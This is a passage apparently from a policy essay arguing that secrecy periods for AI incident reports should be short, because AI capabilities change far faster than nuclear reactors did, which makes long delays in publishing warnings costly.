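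AI also changes much faster than reactors did, so delay does more harm. The dispute over swelling fuel rods took nearly three years, but reactors changed little in that time. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate it would grow about 35-fold in three years, and a warning published then would describe systems that companies had long since replaced. American officials normally mark a classified document for release after ten years if they cannot name an earlier date. For most incident reports, a few months of secrecy would give companies time to repair the weakness, and the remaining years would protect very little.
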